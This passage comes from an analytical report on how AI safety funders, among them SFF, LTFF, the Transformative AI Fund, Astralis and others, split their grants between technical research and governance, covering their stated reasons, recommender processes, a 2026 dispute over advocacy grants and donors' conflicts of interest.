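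The restrictions are governance goals because someone has to write and enforce the rules, but some also require technical work. A regulator could rely on an off-switch only if developers couldn't easily bypass it, and engineers would have to design one like that. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a 2024 round dedicated to "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are mechanisms in AI hardware that could check or enforce limits on its use. SFF had estimated $1 million to $4 million for the round, and the total was $4.1 million. In 2026 Tallinn put $274,000 toward TamperSec's hardware security for verifying AI use and protecting model weights.

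Someone who classifies grants by method would count these as technical, although they serve Tallinn's aim of restricting AI. His priorities therefore show a preference for particular outcomes more clearly than a preference for policy staff over engineers. Manifund's summary contains no argument that governance does more good per dollar than technical research.

### How SFF's recommenders can reach a different result

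SFF uses Tallinn's priorities as guidance, but its recommenders may support applications outside them. In 2026, for example, Tallinn's share of the recommendations included $250,000 for Pronomos Capital Management, partly for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions, and $70,000 for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because it lets the funders and recommenders simulate many ways of delegating the money. SFF says its software goes to each recommender in turn and uses that recommender's estimates of the applicants' value to decide where the next money goes. Suppose a funder who prefers governance lets a like-minded recommender allocate $3 million and one who prefers technical research allocate $1 million. If each recommender supports only their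 preferred kind of work, a quarter of the money goes to technical research.

The choice of recommenders therefore matters a lot, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changes them often. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan for the Main Track. SFF named four different people for that track in 2025, although some recommenders in both years were anonymous. Two of the four, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had already turned from technical research to advocacy. Their views may help explain why the Main Track leaned heavily toward governance in 2025. The two named Freedom Track recommenders, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years.

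The separate tracks also give people with different priorities their own share of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) says that SFF created the Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024, with recommenders who focus on those values. In 2025, the Freedom Track's recommenders supplied most of the money for SFF's largest technical grants.

Some results may not reflect anyone's priorities. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 Main Track recommender describes a colleague whose estimates initially gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague raised some limits after the writer objected. Another recommender, who thought the passage might be about them, replied that the numbers had made more sense in context. The writer also suspected that several recommenders had misunderstood the settings for matching pledges or left them at their defaults.

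The recommenders had little time to correct such errors. The applications were so long that the writer probably read none in full. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the sister company that runs the process, replied that it had asked recommenders to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but required them to form opinions on only 50.

SFF's money has also sometimes come from donors with different aims. Its announcement for the second half of 2023 lists both Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute as funders, and Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz funded the 2026 round together. Manifund describes the 2026 round as the first with more than one funder, but the 2023 announcement contradicts this.

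### The 2026 dispute over advocacy grants

In 2026 SFC limited what SFF's recommenders could fund. The critical post describes new eligibility policies, including some meant to keep SFF from funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. The writer found the policies confusing and argued that they wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and could cause SFF to miss good grants. A second recommender endorsed the post but had not yet written about their own greatest concern, because SFF had suggested waiting for its final policy in September.

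Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that SFC takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps make, so it may refuse a grant that recommenders support, most often when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. This applies to both technical and governance work, though it is more likely to affect campaigns.

SFC asked a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding positive or negative opinions on disputed proposals. In early messages to recommenders, SFC wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants. SFC attributed the mistake to internal confusion about the panel's role, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

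SFC has named four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI were also recipients in the 2026 round. SFC wanted advice from groups that work in the same area as the proposed grants, but those groups may also compete with the applicants for money. SFC typically tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders can see who gave which opinion. An applicant therefore can't find out from SFC whether a competitor opposed its grant.

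In its final list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for the protest group PauseAI Global, which shows that SFF did not ban advocacy. Smaller amounts went to PauseAI's German group and to Humans in Control, the grassroots group founded in January. Moskovitz's contribution is notable because critics had accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to support such groups.

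However, four policy and advocacy groups that were among SFF's largest recipients in 2025 are not among its 2026 recipients: the AI Policy Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode AI. SFF recommended a total of $4.53 million for them in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears in 2026 only as the charity that receives money for two other projects.

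SFC's policies could explain some of these absences, but the groups may also have found other donors, lost the recommenders' support or not applied. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which does research rather than campaigning, also dropped off the list. SFF's list contains only the grants that went ahead, so it can't show how many refused applications were for advocacy.

In a September update that Manifund quotes, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The dispute showed that SFF's split between technical and governance work can depend on a company that didn't choose the recommenders' priorities or supply the money. SFC expects to decline more grants if AI-related "chaos" increases.

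Concern about reputation can affect technical researchers too. When SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth in October, it cited public statements he had made that it found "objectionable" and contrary to its values. It had already paid him a speculation grant. The decision was about his statements, so it doesn't indicate that SFF had become less interested in technical research.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

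The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported both technical and policy projects. Its closure in August 2026 shows how an organization's legal and reputational limits can influence its grants. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's lead, Caleb Parikh, gives his own reasons for the closure and warns that the other managers might disagree with some of them.

Parikh said that few other funders supported AI safety when LTFF started in 2017, but that several had since set up large programs for technical research, policy, career changes and fieldbuilding. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

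Parikh also disagreed with the common view, held by Coefficient Giving and others, that AI safety needs more grantmakers. He thought that better judgment about which neglected ideas mattered would do more to help donors spend billions of dollars well than more hours of evaluation would. LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or fieldbuilding and made grants on the side, because he doubted that full-time grantmaking would develop such judgment. But the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity behind EA Funds and LTFF, worked better with dedicated staff who could process many small grants.

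The reason most relevant to governance was legal and reputational difficulty. CEA could easily make most of LTFF's grants, but many of those that excited Parikh most were harder, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and to work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy. Some were legally complicated, and others risked harming the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he was adjusting what he would consider funding to suit CEA's operations. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it.

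The friction affected technical research as well as governance, since individual researchers and for-profit labs can both apply for technical grants. It is not a reason to think governance less valuable. It probably made LTFF's portfolio somewhat less varied than its managers wanted, but Parikh gave no figures showing whether technical research or governance lost more.

The two accounts of the closure differ slightly on who made the decision. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says EA Funds chose to close the fund. Parikh says the choice was made by the managers, who wanted to step back and believed donors had trusted them personally to spend the money well. He also opposed giving the old name to a new team, because that team would have started with a reputation it had not earned.

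LTFF's managers sent most of the fund's remaining money to Lightcone Commons, which has fewer restrictions. It can support individuals, for-profit companies, organizations outside the United States and 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby without limit. Policy grants that were awkward for CEA are therefore easier to make there, although the evaluators still have to decide to fund them. The Transformative AI Fund, LTFF's successor at CEA, also accepts policy applications, and CEA was trying to make such grants easier.

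### Funders that look for gaps

The Transformative AI Fund specializes by the size and age of a project, not by the type of work. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund's grants will typically be below $150,000 and that it does not expect to make any above about $1 million. The fund believes larger funders already serve established organizations well but often find it impractical to assess small grants or reply within weeks.

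The launch post predicts a shortage of organizations, not money. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people made wealthy by AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropy. New groups would need small grants now to be ready for larger ones later. The fund takes open applications in the hope of finding good projects that no funder has thought to request. This favors new founders, whether they work on interpretability or legislation.

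For now, the fund supports work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they involve AI, partly because its team knows less about those fields. It does not cite its team's expertise as a reason for preferring technical research or governance.

The Astralis Foundation says it funds neglected work, and it specializes largely by region. According to Manifund, its work in Asia, including China, aims to strengthen AI safety and cooperation between countries. In Europe it supports AI development as well as safety and governance. It therefore focuses on neglected places at least as much as neglected types of work. Its grants lean toward governance, but a technical group in Singapore could fit its aims just as well as a policy institute in Brussels. It is also considering funding oversight of AI companies, which would strengthen the governance side.

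The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. That aim could favor a policy group that needs money before a vote or a technical team whose grant has fallen through.

SFF could also compensate for the choices of Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures. According to the critical recommender, Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip organizations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund. But the recommender thought SFF's recommenders paid too little attention to this. If so, SFF's tilt toward governance is probably not a deliberate response to Coefficient Giving's technical grants. In 2026, for example, SFF recommended $771,000 of Moskovitz's money for FAR.AI, which already had a much larger grant from Coefficient Giving.

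### Funders that state neither kind of reason

The reasons in the table come from Manifund's descriptions, except for the Transformative AI Fund's, which come from its launch post. "Neither" means the description contains neither a reason for preferring technical research or governance nor a statement that the funder is leaving other work to someone else.

| Funder | Stated focus | Reason |
|---|---|---|
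| Jaan Tallinn | Restrictions on AI and examples of good uses | Preference for restricting AI |
| Transformative AI Fund | Early projects in technical safety and governance | Specialization by size and stage |
| Astralis | Neglected work in Asia and Europe | Specialization by region |
| AISTOF | Time-sensitive gaps | Specialization by speed |
| Schmidt Sciences | Academic science | Neither |
| Future of Life Institute | Media about AI safety, in its only open program | Neither |
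| Longview | Strategies and grant recommendations for major donors | Neither |
| Macroscopic | AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | Neither |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI resilience | Neither |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | People working on a wide range of risks | Neither |

Schmidt Sciences' technical leaning probably comes from being a science foundation. Much of its AI funding is for beneficial uses or faster progress. Its safety program is now called "Science of Trustworthy AI", and its advisers include the computer scientist Percy Liang and Ajeya Cotra, who previously made technical grants at Open Philanthropy. Its staff and advisers can assess interpretability proposals more easily than plans for a lobbying campaign. This explains its technical focus but doesn't show that it considers governance less important.

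The Future of Life Institute favors public communication in its programs. In September 2026 it said its media program was prioritizing content on the AI industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and the risk of losing control of them. It is also reassessing its paused doctoral fellowship, so it might return to supporting more technical research. Readers can't tell from its open program why it would put another dollar into media instead of research.

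Longview advises donors on both technical research and governance, so some of its grants may reflect its clients' wishes as well as its own judgment. It advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those who give more than $100,000. Clients with different interests could receive different recommendations, so the overall split of Longview's grants could depend on who its clients are. Outsiders could better judge Longview's own preferences if it published the split for the Frontier AI Fund separately from that for its private advice.

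Macroscopic names three AI problems, and none belongs only to technical research or only to governance. Preventing misuse could require safeguards inside a model or laws on who can use it. Research on AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, may involve philosophy as well as experiments. Work on cooperation, which aims to keep advanced AI systems out of destructive conflicts, could include technical methods and rules for companies. Macroscopic has a grants director for AI governance, but that isn't an argument that governance matters more than technical research.

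The OpenAI Foundation treats AI's economic effects as part of its resilience agenda, but is developing a separate program for them because it expects them to be large. "Resilience" suggests preparing society to withstand harm from AI, and could include government work such as disease surveillance. The foundation lists its resilience subjects without explaining why AI policy is not among them.

The GTR AI Safety Fund chooses people to fund instead of specifying projects. In its launch announcement, its managing director called for more "independent capital" for AI safety. This reason for having another funder applies equally to technical and governance grantees.

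### Donors' interests

Several funders have reasons to worry about where their money comes from, and those reasons matter most for governance. Astralis has the strictest published rule. It accepts no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy, and it says that no single donor dominates its funding. A group that calls for tougher rules on AI companies can therefore take its grants without appearing to depend on those companies. The rule also prevents Astralis from accepting the donations that many people expect from Anthropic and OpenAI employees.

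The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest, because it holds a stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience team. A law that slowed OpenAI down could reduce the value of the foundation's assets, while better defenses against biological attacks probably wouldn't. This gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid policy work, but there is no public evidence that the conflict influenced its priorities.

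Conflicts of interest can also affect technical grants. Schmidt Sciences ran its 2026 funding call on systems of interacting AI agents jointly with Google DeepMind and other funders. An AI company can support such research without paying for work on regulating its products. Mercor's fund for technical safety research is open to small startups but excludes those that sell AI training data, which is Mercor's business.

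Tallinn has invested in AI companies, so the restrictions he favors could cost him money. Macroscopic also invests for profit in the areas where it gives grants, which could create a conflict of interest if it funded policy work that affected companies it had invested in.
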